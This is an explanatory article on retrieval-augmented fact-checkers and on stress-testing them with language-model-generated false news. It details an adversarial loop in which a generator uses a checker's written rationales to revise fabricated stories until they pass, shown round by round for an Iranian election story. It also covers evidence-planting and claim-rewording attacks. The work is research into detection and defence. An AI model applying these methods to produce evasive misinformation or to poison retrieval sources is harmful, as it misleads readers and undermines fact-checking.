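# Adversarially generated false news as a stress test for retrieval-augmented fact-checkers

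## How retrieval-augmented fact-checkers work and why old claims no longer test them

An automated fact-checker is a program that takes a claim or a news item and judges whether it is true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, Snopes and Agence France-Presse do this by hand, but they can check only a small part of what circulates online, and computer scientists have tried to automate the work since the mid-2010s. Most current systems rely on large language models, which are programs that learn to interpret and produce language from very large collections of text. A model's training data contain no events after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff, so developers usually add a search step that fetches documents relevant to the claim, and the system uses them to judge it. Such a system is called retrieval-augmented. Papers use "detector", "verifier" and "checker" more or less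 interchangeably for the whole system.

Fact-checking organisations have begun to try out retrieval-augmented checkers, and many people put the same questions to ordinary chatbots, so it matters whether these systems can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. One way to find out is to have another language model, the generator, write false news, and to count how much of it the checker accepts. Researchers turned to generated news partly because the older test material, claims that fact-checking websites had already ruled on, was no longer a good test. A checker can score well on such claims for reasons that have little to do with weighing evidence.

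### From claim to verdict

A news item about the invented town of Marrowby might read, "Marrowby library to open on Sundays from May after council doubles its budget." If the Sunday opening is real but the council raised the budget by only a tenth, the item is false in one detail.

The checker first needs a search query, and the simplest choice is the unaltered headline. The checkers in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) send the headline to a retriever, which searches a collection or the web, and then pass the five highest-ranked documents to the language model.

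A retriever can work by matching words. BM25, a standard formula of this kind, adds up a score for each document over the words of the query:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here t ranges over the words in the query, f is the number of times t occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words, so "Marrowby" counts far more than "council". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and the same number of occurrences adds less in a longer document. With the usual settings, k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word's weight is multiplied by 1 for a single occurrence in a document of average length, by about 1.67 for three occurrences, and by about 1.33 for three occurrences in a document twice as long.

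Dense retrievers can match a query to a document even when the two share no words. A neural network converts the query and every document into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers, and is trained to give texts on the same subject similar vectors. The retriever then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can connect "budget" with "funding", which BM25 cannot. Which method finds more depends on the material. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested both kinds on several collections. On SciFact, a set of expert-written claims with biomedical abstracts as evidence, a dense system called AIC CTU placed 73% of the relevant abstracts among its first five results, against 22% for TF-IDF, a word-matching method closely related to BM25. On ClimateCheck, where the claims are social-media posts and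 the evidence is a pool of 394,269 scientific abstracts, the figures for the same two systems were 10% and 8%.

These percentages are values of Recall@k, the share of a claim's relevant documents, as marked by annotators, that appear among the first k results. If two council documents are relevant to the Marrowby item and one of them is in the top five, Recall@5 is 50%.

The search query comes from the item being checked, so an error in the item also affects the search. Chen and colleagues give an example in which their generator changed the setting of a report on Iran's 2024 parliamentary election to Saudi Arabia. Their dense retriever, searching 811,000 news articles, returned stories about votes in Ireland, Venezuela and Senegal, among others. Google's top result was a report on the actual Iranian election.

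Suppose the search for Marrowby returns the council's minutes, a piece from the local paper and three irrelevant pages. The language model receives this evidence together with the item and gives a verdict, which may be a label (supported, refuted, not enough information) or a number. Chen and colleagues ask for a plausibility score from 1 to 10, sample the answer many times and take the average. Marrowby might get a 3, with a written explanation, called the rationale, that the budget rose by a tenth according to the minutes. If the retriever had missed the minutes, the whole item might well have scored an 8 because the local paper confirmed one detail, the Sunday opening. In the Duke team's set-up, a separate request to the model produces the rationale, so it is better read as an explanation of what looks suspicious than as a record of how the model reached the score.

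Newer checkers are often agentic, meaning the model plans its own searches and decides when to stop. The pipeline in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) splits a complex claim into sub-claims, searches Google, extracts the usable facts, and produces a justification and a verdict. For Marrowby, the model might ask whether the library will open on Sundays, from which month, and by how much the council raised the budget. The budget question targets the false detail, which a search on the whole headline could easily miss. *ClaimCheck* (2025) adds a loop in which the model summarises and analyses what it has found, checks for gaps, and writes another query if any remain.

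Searching takes money and time, so *FIRE* (2024) has the model search only when it is not confident enough to answer from its own knowledge. This cut the cost of running the model by an average factor of 7.6 and the cost of search by 16.5, with slightly better accuracy. It presumably also leaves the checker more vulnerable to attack, since a false item that the model confidently judges to be true will never trigger a search. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, raise a related worry about agentic checkers in general, that an error at one step can spread through later reasoning and actions.

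### How researchers score a checker

When a fact-checker's verdict is a number, the result depends on the cutoff chosen for "true". AUC-ROC needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

Suppose a checker gives three true items the scores 9, 8 and 6, and three false items 8.5, 4 and 3. There are nine ways to pair a true item with a false one. The true item with a 9 scores higher than all three false items, and the true items with an 8 and a 6 each score higher than two of them. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC-ROC is 78%. Accuracy on the same scores depends on the threshold. The checker gets four of the six items right if scores above 7 count as true, and five if scores above 5 do. AUC-ROC doesn't depend on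 a threshold, but it measures only the order of the scores. If a checker raised every score by the same amount, its AUC-ROC would not change, although more false items could pass a fixed threshold.

Many studies of attacks instead report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked items on which the attack leads the checker to a wrong verdict. The rate depends on which items are counted. For example, a checker might reject 80 of 100 false claims before any attack. After an adversary rewords all 100, 20 of those 80 pass, and the 20 that passed before still do. The reported ASR is 25% (20 of 80) if a researcher counts only claims the checker had judged correctly, but 40% (40 of 100) if the researcher counts every wrong verdict after the attack.

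### Where an adversary can act

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) surveys 53 published attacks and sorts them by whether the attacker manipulates the claim, the evidence, or both together.

Attacks on the claim are the most common, with 38 of the 53. The adversary leaves the documents unchanged and rewords the claim or writes a new one so that the search misses the relevant page or the model misreads it. Even rephrasing claims in a chatty style lowered one retriever's recall from 90% to 72.2% on FEVER, a widely used collection of claims that draws on Wikipedia.

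Another 13 attacks tamper with the evidence and leave the claim unchanged. The attacker may alter an existing document so that the retriever no longer finds it, or plant a false one where the retriever may find it. For Marrowby, the false document could be a page of forged council minutes.

The remaining two attacks build the claim and evidence as a pair, and they target a habit that models learn in training. FEVER's claim writers tended to use certain phrases, such as "did not", in claims that the evidence refutes, so a model can learn to judge by the phrase and ignore the evidence. To remove this clue and test whether a model relies on it, the tester starts with a claim that the library opens on Sundays and a page that confirms it, then adds a claim that the library stays closed on Sundays and a page that confirms that. Swapping the pages yields two refuted pairs. Each claim now appears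 once as supported and once as refuted, so its wording doesn't indicate which label is correct. On such pairs, the accuracy of 2019 checkers dropped by more than 20 points, to below 60%.

Liu and colleagues leave out fake-news detection, in which the checker judges a whole news story rather than a single claim from one, but their scheme applies to it fairly easily. Under it, a true news story that a generator has rewritten to contain an error counts as an attack on the claim, even when the generator revises the story using the checker's rationale.

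### Why collections of checked claims became weak tests

For years the obvious source of test items was the archive of a fact-checking website, which supplies both the claim and a professional verdict. Chen and colleagues examined how well two such archives test current models. They collected 9,244 items from PolitiFact, which mostly rates statements by American politicians, dating from 2015 to August 2024, and 3,212 items from Snopes, which covers rumours of all kinds, from 2016 to October 2024. They counted the upper three of PolitiFact's six truthfulness grades as true and the lower three as false. They then had several models score the items without search and computed AUC-ROC for each year, after discarding items from the larger class so that true and false were equally frequent.

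The two archives gave opposite trends. On Snopes, GPT-4o (the May 2024 version, with a knowledge cutoff in October 2023) was nearly perfect on old items but clearly worse on items from around the cutoff and later. Adding Google results largely restored its performance. On PolitiFact, the models did better on newer items without any search, and this trend continued in 2024, past their cutoffs and even their release dates. The models could not have read about events that happened after their release, so they must have been using something other than knowledge of those events to tell true from false.

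At least three different things can inflate a score here, and since each calls for a different remedy it is worth keeping them apart.

**Training contamination** means that the model's training data included the claim or the outcome of the story. Chen and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores on old Snopes items to contamination, though easy claims would also produce such scores. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested for contamination more directly. They gave the model Qwen3-14B 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, without evidence, and then repeated the test with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims that the model recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this drop, because it fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. The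 model now called almost everything false, and 68% of the claims are false. Masking also removes information that a model could legitimately use to judge a claim, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before nearly all of the events. GPT-2-XL recognised more of the true claims after masking, which makes recall of outcomes the likelier explanation for most of Qwen's drop.

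**Label leakage** happens at the time of judging, when the retriever finds the answer itself. *RAEGNet* (2026), which presents a detector for fake news in text and images, counts evidence as leakage if it repeats the dataset's annotation or gives an explicit final verdict on the claim, but accepts independent facts even if they came out after the news item. Under this rule, a Snopes article headed "False" is leakage, while a later report on what the council decided is legitimate evidence.

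*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows how common leakage can be. The researchers tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims and asked for the exact grade on the six-point scale. Standard models without search did badly, with macro-F1 between about 0.1 and 0.3. (F1 combines, for one label, how often the checker is right when it uses the label and how many of the label's items it finds; macro-F1 averages this over all labels equally, and 1 is perfect.) Search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50, but 46% of its answers, or roughly seven in ten of those that cited any page, linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, including the verdicts, the best models reached about 0.9. Finding PolitiFact's verdict is useful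 to readers who want to know it, but it is a nearly worthless measure of whether a model can weigh evidence.

The low scores without search also limit what can be concluded from the PolitiFact trend. Telling the upper half of the scale from the lower half is much easier than telling "mostly true" from "half true", and good results on the first task do not carry over to the second.

The recovery on Snopes is ambiguous for the same reason. Google may have returned independent reporting on recent events or the Snopes verdict itself, and the study does not separate their contributions to the gain. Developers of newer benchmarks try to keep such verdicts out of the search results. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the QuanTemp++ collection, removed pages from over 150 fact-checking domains and restricted searches to the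 time before each claim. However, Lu and Setiawan cite work in which search engines returned later pages despite date filters.

Even when the fact-checks themselves are removed, evidence published after a claim makes a test easier than checking a new claim. Lu and Setiawan dated the remaining evidence for 2,513 AVeriTeC claims. Qwen3-14B scored 78.2% with only documents from before the claim and 84.4% with all documents, a gap of 6.3 points before rounding. Part of that gap arises because they found no datable earlier evidence for 54% of the claims, which left the model with nothing to read. Where earlier evidence existed, the gain was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. On QuanTemp++, where only about 4% of the evidence postdates the claim, there was practically no difference.

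Superficial patterns are the remaining explanation for the PolitiFact results. Chen and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 with far less knowledge of the world than the GPT models. Trained on claims from 2015 and tested on claims from 2016, it reached an AUC-ROC of 68.0%. Trained on 2022 and tested on 2023 and 2024, it reached 76.5%, about as good as GPT-3.5. RoBERTa's 2019 pretraining cannot have included the events of 2023. The team then removed the speaker's name and the date and paraphrased the claims, and the upward trend persisted after each change. GPT-4o's scores for true claims had stayed fairly stable over the years, while its scores for false claims had fallen.

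Two changes in the archive seem to explain this. Among the false items, PolitiFact's "false" grade had become more common relative to the milder "barely true", and claims in both grades had become less plausible. The researchers read through examples and found that older false claims often exaggerated something real, so a checker had to consult voting records or other documents, whereas many recent ones were so sensational that a reader could reject them by common sense. They based this comparison on their reading of a sample and did not measure it. A checker may therefore keep improving on PolitiFact without getting better at handling evidence.

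Testing with recent claims helps less than one would expect. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined a benchmark whose fact-checking articles all appeared after the models' cutoffs and found that some of the claims were still strongly contaminated. A new claim may concern a law passed ten years ago or follow from several older facts. *LiveFact* (2026) addresses this problem by testing each model both on supplied evidence and on its own knowledge. Chen and colleagues instead started with true news published after the cutoff and had a generator introduce errors, because no fact-checker had already ruled on the new falsehoods.

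### How checkers do on ordinary claims

Interpreting a drop in accuracy under attack requires a baseline on ordinary claims, and recent baselines are modest. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) tested an agentic checker called DEFAME on 491 AVeriTeC claims with four possible labels, along with a version that could consult instructions distilled from Agence France-Presse's guidelines. Depending on the model, DEFAME was right on 67% to 74% of the claims and the guided version on 69% to 77%, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieving the best result. Nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are labelled "refuted", so a program that always gave that answer would not be very far behind. Macro-F1 stayed at about 0.5 or below throughout, apparently largely because checkers rarely identify claims whose evidence is conflicting or cherry-picked.

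A good result on one collection also does not predict a good result on another. Usmanova and colleagues tested nine methods on four collections under the same conditions. SANCTUARY, the runner-up in AVeriTeC's 2025 competition, had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on SciFact and 0.31 on ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck, a simple statistical classifier given only the words of the claim and no evidence was right 60% of the time, against 37% for SANCTUARY and 40% for the competition's winner, AIC CTU. Superficial patterns evidently occur outside PolitiFact too. The researchers also caution against reading much into gaps of less than about five points, because the labels are noisy. In a sample of 40 apparent errors, 38% were debatable cases or mistakes in the annotation. Two language models reviewed that sample, and they agreed only moderately.

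Much of the weakness comes from the search. When the team replaced retrieved documents with those that human annotators had selected, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points for two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. They repeated the exercise on small samples with a newer and stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and added an agent in the style of *FIRE* that could ask for a second round of search:

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
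|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One search by word matching | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Up to two rounds of search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Documents selected by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The AVeriTeC sample is so small that the gap between giving the model no evidence and giving it the annotators' evidence is only four claims. Poor search results made a much larger difference, cutting the model's correct verdicts from 51 to 24 (second row). Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model, and the results support this for the retriever they tested, which supplied three passages found by word matching. However, the 81% accuracy without evidence may overstate the model's judgement. Most AVeriTeC claims concern events from around 2020, long before the model's training ended, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model judged the claims well or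 remembered the outcomes.

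## Generating false news with the checker's own feedback

Researchers have used language models to write false news since at least 2019, usually with a single request per article. Chen and colleagues added a loop in which a retrieval-augmented checker scores each false story and gives reasons to doubt it, and the generator uses those reasons to revise the story. Over six rounds, the AUC-ROC of a checker built on GPT-4o fell from 82.4% to 64.9%. Details of the set-up determine how much of that fall is due to the feedback and how far it extends to other checkers.

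### Writing false news in one pass

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, trained a model called Grover on 120 gigabytes of news. Grover learned to generate any of an article's five fields (website domain, date, authors, headline and body) from the others. Given a domain, date and headline, it writes a matching body, and it can then replace the headline with one that suits the body better. Crowd workers rated propaganda from real websites 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness on average, and Grover's versions, written from the same headlines and other details, 2.42. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than the originals.

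This procedure doesn't establish which statements in an article are false. Zellers and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell machine-written articles from human-written ones, so an entirely accurate article would have counted as fake if Grover had written it. Grover itself was the best detector, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best other model.

Later generators started from existing stories. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write new articles from the titles and descriptions of false stories written by people. It produced 97 articles from PolitiFact material and 4,084 from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity gossip. The researchers trained ten small classifiers, which caught at least 97% of the machine-written fakes but only 30% to 78% of the human-written ones. The classifiers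 also did much worse on real news paraphrased by ChatGPT than on the original wording, often labelling the paraphrases fake. They had partly learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, which is a risk in any test where a machine writes only the false items.

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) compares several ways of using a model to produce misinformation. One is to rewrite an existing falsehood in a calmer and more convincing style. Another, called information manipulation, is to turn a true passage into a misleading one. Ten crowd workers recognised 41% of human-written false items, 24% of the rewritten ones and 34% of the manipulated ones. *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for health news in which a model picks out the key elements of a real article, changes some of them, and writes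 up the result in the style and length of the original. None of these methods gives the generator a checker's feedback and has it try again.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o without search on their own items and on samples from the two 2023 datasets. Its AUC-ROC was 81.8% on the GossipCop articles, 88.8% on the PolitiFact articles, 84.3% on the rewritten falsehoods and 85.4% on the manipulated true stories. On their own items, it was 58.5% after the first round of the loop and 48.8% after the last. With 402 true and 402 false items, the standard error of an AUC-ROC near 50% is about 2 points, so the last figure is indistinguishable from guessing.

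Most of the gap between the old sets and the new one probably doesn't come from the loop. The manipulated stories are the closest match in design because they also began as true news, but they come from an archive that was several years old when OpenAI trained GPT-4o. The new stories appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without search, a model has little basis for detecting a changed name or date in a story it has never seen, however crudely the change was made. Only the drop from 58.5% to 48.8% measures what the repeated rounds added.

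### The loop step by step

The false stories were based on 431 stories that NBC News published between 1 and 13 March 2024, each consisting of a headline and a short description, about 41 words on average. All models in the study had knowledge cutoffs of December 2023 or earlier. A single model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, wrote, filtered and scored the false stories in the loop and explained what was suspicious about them.

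Suppose the true story is "Marrowby library to open on Sundays from May after council raises budget by a tenth." A preparatory round, without ranking or feedback, produces one plain rewrite containing an error. Six full rounds follow, and in each the generator writes eight candidates. The team asked it for believable factual errors without specifying which ones, so it might move the opening to June, double the budget increase, or change the library to a museum.

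Two filters then remove unsuitable candidates. GPT-4o compares each candidate with the true story ten times, and the candidate passes only if GPT-4o finds a conflict in more than eight of the comparisons. A paraphrase ("after a ten per cent rise in the council's budget") should fail. The other filter limits editing by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. More than 60% of the tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes, must overlap with the original. A candidate that turned the library story into a long report on a scandal at the town hall would fail. If no candidate passes both filters, the generator writes a new batch. Some invalid rewrites still get through, and the team removed 29 of the 431 final pairs by hand.

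The checker gives every surviving candidate a plausibility score, and the highest score wins:

f̂ᵢ = argmax g(fᵢⱼ | c), taken over all fᵢⱼ in Fᵢ

Fᵢ is the set of surviving candidates for story i, fᵢⱼ is one of them, c is the retrieved evidence, and g is the checker's plausibility score given that evidence. "Argmax" means the candidate with the highest score, not the score itself. If the June version scores 5.8, the museum version 4.1 and the inflated-budget version 3.2, then f̂ᵢ is the June version.

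Finally, the checker searches for evidence on the winning text and, in response to a separate request, lists the three most suspicious things about it. The generator receives this rationale along with the winning text and the original story. If the search found the council's minutes, the rationale may cite May as the opening month in those minutes. In the next round, the generator can restore May and change a detail the minutes don't cover, such as the reason for the council's decision.

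The formula compares only candidates from the same round, so a round can end with a less plausible story than the one before. The editing limit is always measured against the true story, which prevents six rounds of small changes from adding up to an unrelated text.

### Why the search runs only for the winner

Read strictly, the formula requires a separate search for every candidate, because the headline is the search query and each candidate may have its own. For 431 stories, eight candidates and six rounds, that is 20,688 searches, not counting replacement batches. To reduce this number to 2,586, or one search per story per round, Chen and colleagues search only for the top candidate at the end of a round and use the results to judge the next round's candidates. They expect the evidence to stay relevant because the editing limit keeps the candidates similar.

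This shortcut is reasonable when the error is in the description and the headline stays the same, because a new search would return the same documents. It works less well when a candidate changes the subject of the headline. A version that moves the library to another town would still be checked against documents about Marrowby, and might score higher or lower than it would with its own search results. The shortcut can therefore lead the loop to select the wrong candidate, but it doesn't distort the published scores, because the final evaluation runs a new search for each item.

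During the loop, the checker that gave feedback searched the team's own collection of news articles from March 2024. The team used Google only for the final evaluation because those searches went through a commercial service that charges for each query. The team filtered both sources to remove NBC's own pages and exact copies of the stories, but kept other outlets' reports of the same events.

### How far the scores fell

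The evaluation tested each of five models without search, with the in-house news collection, and with Google. The table gives AUC-ROC in per cent for the false stories from the first and last of the six full rounds.

| Checker | No search | In-house news | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.0 → 50.7 | 76.1 → 62.4 | 84.1 → 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.6 → 51.6 | 74.9 → 62.8 | 82.6 → 73.7 |
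| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 53.7 → 50.3 | 69.3 → 57.6 | 78.2 → 69.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 58.5 → 48.8 | 82.4 → 64.9 | 93.1 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 60.5 → 54.0 | 81.3 → 67.4 | 93.3 → 86.6 |

GPT-4o with the in-house collection lost the most, 17.5 points. The true stories were the same in both rounds, so the change comes from the false ones, which had become more plausible to the checker. Average precision, a related measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, fell by 16.7 points.

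The score fell by 5.5 points in the second round and by another 12.0 over the next four, an average of 3 points per round. The experiment ended after six rounds with the score at 64.9%, and more rounds might have lowered it further. The first round already used a rationale for the preparatory rewrite and picked the best of the surviving candidates, so the total fall of 17.5 points excludes any effect of that initial feedback and selection.

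Without search, all five models were close to guessing from the first round on. The true stories are NBC's text and the false ones are GPT-4o's, so a checker could have scored well by recognising machine style and distrusting it. None of the five seems to have done so to any useful extent, which also eases a worry raised by the results of Su and colleagues.

### Transfer to other models and other evidence

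The generator received feedback from only one checker, GPT-4o with the in-house collection. The other results show how much the stories also lower the performance of checkers whose feedback was not used to generate them.

With the same collection, the other four models lost between 11.7 and 13.9 points, which is two-thirds to four-fifths of what GPT-4o lost. The stories had therefore become harder for other models too. GPT-4o began slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 in this setting and ended 2.5 points behind. Such a small difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the generator had adapted partly to GPT-4o specifically.

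Changing the evidence made more difference than changing the model. With evidence from Google, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points, less than half of its loss with the in-house collection. The other models lost between 6.7 and 8.9, so GPT-4o was no longer at a particular disadvantage. One likely reason is that the rationales had effectively revealed to the generator which details the in-house articles could expose. A page that only Google found could still expose an error that those articles didn't cover.

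Some of the damage persisted when both the model and the evidence changed. The generator may have moved from conspicuous errors to details that few outlets report, which would make the stories harder for any checker. Another possible explanation is that the models share a weakness, such as a tendency to classify a story as true when most of it matches the evidence. Both explanations predict the same transfer, and the study has no experiment that separates them. A careful reader could usually still find the answer. When the researchers checked 100 last-round items with Google, without seeing the labels, they reached 99% accuracy.

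The quality of the search mattered more than the six rounds of attack. GPT-4o scored 86.1% with Google after the last round, higher than its 82.4% with the in-house collection after the first round. Google's advantage may come from its wider coverage and its tolerance of errors in the query, and perhaps also from pages that appeared after the collection was complete.

The scores in the Google column, including the 86.1%, measure resistance to stories designed against a different search. The team left out a direct attack on the Google-backed checker because of the cost of the queries. An adversary who could obtain that checker's rationales might push its score down much further, as happened with the in-house collection.

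### What the rationale contributes

The loop does several things at once. It gives the generator repeated attempts, picks the best of several candidates, and passes on a written explanation. To separate these, Chen and colleagues varied the feedback and tested each version against the same checker, GPT-4o with the in-house collection:

| Feedback in the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
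| Rationale written with retrieved evidence | 82.4 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| Rationale written without retrieval | 85.1 | 80.4 | 71.4 |
| No rationale, ranking by scores with retrieval | 86.1 | 82.0 | not run |
| No rationale, ranking by scores without retrieval | 84.9 | 81.1 | not run |

The rationale with evidence was the most effective from the start, and by round six the score was 6.5 points lower with it than with the rationale without evidence. The researchers conclude that a stronger checker leads to a stronger generator, because the generator can exploit weaknesses in how the checker uses its documents.

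The figures support that, although rationales written without any search still lowered the score of a checker that did search from 85.1% to 71.4%. A model that reads only the story can evidently provide much of the useful feedback. It can point out odd details or parts of the story that don't fit together, and fixing those faults helps against any checker.

Retrieval seems to help the attacker mainly through the checker's written rationale. When the generator received no rationale, ranking the candidates with retrieved evidence worked no better than ranking them without it (82.0% against 81.1% after two rounds). Adding the rationale to the retrieval version lowered its 82.0% by a further 5.1 points. Unlike a score, which only shows which attempt did best, a rationale identifies the detail that gave the story away.

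The team lacked the resources to run the versions without a rationale for more than two rounds, so it is unclear how far six rounds of selection alone would have lowered the score. Each version also appears to have been run only once, and differences of a point or two could easily change in a repeat. Against GPT-4o without search, the order of the two rationales was reversed, with scores after two rounds of 53.1% for the one written without evidence and 54.4% for the one written with it. If that small difference is real, feedback works best against the kind of checker that supplied it.

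These findings bear on how much a public checker should reveal. Professional fact-checkers publish their reasons, and Chen and colleagues regard an adversary who reads them as a realistic threat. Withholding the explanation would probably slow such an adversary. It wouldn't stop one who could submit many versions and see the scores, since selecting versions by score alone also lowered the checker's results from one round to the next.

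### The Iranian election story, round by round

One of the NBC stories reported that Iran had held its first parliamentary election since the mass protests of 2022, which followed the death of Mahsa Amini and were over mandatory hijab laws. Turnout on 1 March 2024 was apparently low amid calls for a boycott.

In round one, the generator changed Iran to Saudi Arabia and little else. The checker gave the result a plausibility score of 2.06 out of 10. Its rationale contained three points: Saudi Arabia has an appointed consultative assembly and no elected parliament, Amini and the hijab protests are connected to Iran, and the retrieved news didn't mention a Saudi election. The first two points came from the model's general knowledge. The search had found nothing on the Iranian vote and contributed only the third point.

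Round two had similar inconsistencies. By round three the generator had put Iran back in the story and changed the cause of the protests to a rise in fuel prices. This also fixed the search query, so four of the five retrieved articles now covered the actual election. The checker could object in its rationale that they consistently attributed the protests to the hijab laws and Amini's death. The score rose only to 3.52, but the better evidence had made the checker's objection more specific, which gave the generator more precise feedback on what to change.

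The round-five version put the election on Saturday and attributed the protests to disputed local council policies after a building collapsed in the Iranian city of Abadan. It also replaced the low turnout with "mixed reactions". This version scored 9.17, close to the average of 9.3 GPT-4o gave true stories when it had retrieved evidence. The generator had moved from an error about the whole country to a wrong weekday and an obscure cause. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to connect well-known events with less publicised ones in ways that are hard to refute.

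The rationale for round five complicates that reading. It correctly included the facts that other sources put the election on Friday and didn't give the Abadan collapse as the cause of the protests. So the checker had evidence against the story and could describe the conflict when asked, but still gave a score typical of true news. The prompt for the rationale requests three suspicious points whatever the score, so a true story would get them too, and their presence can't by itself settle the verdict. In this case, though, a system that had considered the objections before scoring might have caught the error. The researchers chose this one example to illustrate the loop, so it doesn't show how often the checker's score conflicts with its rationale.

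### A loop that keeps the falsehood fixed

In the Duke team's loop, the false statement can change from round to round, as it did in the Iranian story. *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025) describes a loop that tries to keep the statement the same. The generator starts with news that is already false, from a Chinese social-media collection and from GossipCop, and makes it more convincing while preserving its meaning.

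The checker in this loop is a staged debate. Language models argue for and against the news item in opening statements, questioning and rebuttal, and closing statements, and another model acts as judge. After the verdict, one model describes what the debate exposed, a second proposes improvements, and a third rewrites the generator's standing instructions. Tian and colleagues model this process on neural network training, replacing the numerical error with written criticism and the numerical adjustment with written advice.

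They reward the generator for two things in equal measure:

reward = 0.5 × evasion + 0.5 × similarity

Evasion is 1 if the judge accepts the item and 0 otherwise. A separate model rates the item's similarity to the original false story from 0 to 1. Each item's score is the mean of evasion and similarity, and the reward is the average score over the items generated. An item that the judge accepts with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.8, while an unchanged item that the judge rejects scores 0.5. The loop stops when neither side improves by more than a small margin, or after a fixed number of rounds.

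The refined stories reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 53.4% on average in Chinese and 34.2% in English. The detectors included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, both used without search, so these figures are weak evidence about retrieval-augmented checkers and can't be compared with the AUC-ROC results. Comparing the designs is more useful. If refinement really preserves a story's meaning, any fall in performance must come from better wording and argument. In the Duke experiments, the generator could also replace an error that the evidence exposed with one that it didn't, so the results combine both effects.

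### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a run of the Duke loop against the leading models of 2026. Repeating the evaluation on the original stories would not be a fair test, because March 2024 is now before the models' knowledge cutoffs. *LiveFact*, which lists the dataset as AdvFake, marks it as not updated and gives GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff as August 2025. Such a model may have learned about the Iranian election in training. A fair repeat would need fresh news, which the published code allows for. It would preferably also use a 2026 model as the generator, since an attacker would have access to better models.

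The closest thing to an update is an evaluation in *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A newer generator, GPT-5.3 Instant, wrote the false stories, but it received no feedback from the checkers, which were all small models.

There is better evidence that newer models cope with generated false news in general. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 6,798 false articles, most of them written by GPT-5 mini from claims that Snopes had checked. Some articles expand a false statement into a full story. Others take a true claim and alter a detail, place it in the wrong context or invent a context for it. A small model then polished each article, either by revising it one to three times or by producing three versions and keeping the one it rated most convincing. The generator never received a checker's verdict.

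Newer models detected far more of the false articles. Among articles that went through successive revisions, GPT-4o (November 2024 version) detected 29.2% of those built on a false statement and 1.6% of those that slightly distorted a true claim. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.1 (November 2025) detected 87.6% and 51.7% respectively, and Gemini 3 Flash detected 94.7% and 66.0%. The small distortions, which most resemble the errors in the Duke dataset, were still the hardest or nearly the hardest kind for both newer models to detect.

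Given these results, a 2026 checker would probably start from a higher score than GPT-4o did in 2024, but they don't show how far six rounds of feedback would lower it. The models had no search, and the underlying Snopes claims may have been in their training data. Wang and colleagues also tested only false articles, so a model that called every article fake would score 100%. GPT-4o's 1.6% may reflect a reluctance to call anything fake as much as an inability to tell fake articles from real ones.

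## Making sure the test items are really false

The drops in score that Chen and colleagues measured are meaningful only if the generator's stories are false, and language models don't reliably produce falsehoods on request. A model asked to put an error into a true story sometimes only rewords it, and a model asked to reword a false claim sometimes corrects it. In both cases, a true item enters the test labeled "false", and if the checker accepts it, the tester wrongly counts a mistake.

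A generator can make true news false by introducing any false detail, but when it rewrites a claim that is already false, it must keep that particular falsehood. For example, the claim might be that Marrowby's council doubled the library's budget, when the budget actually rose by a tenth. The rewrite "the library will get twice as much money" is still false, but "the library will get more money" is true, so a checker would be right to accept it.

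Liu and colleagues argue that an attack is effective only if the label stays correct after the change. They also found that studies report inconsistently on whether their attacks preserve meaning, and that the field has no common evaluation framework.

### Plausible stories tend to be true

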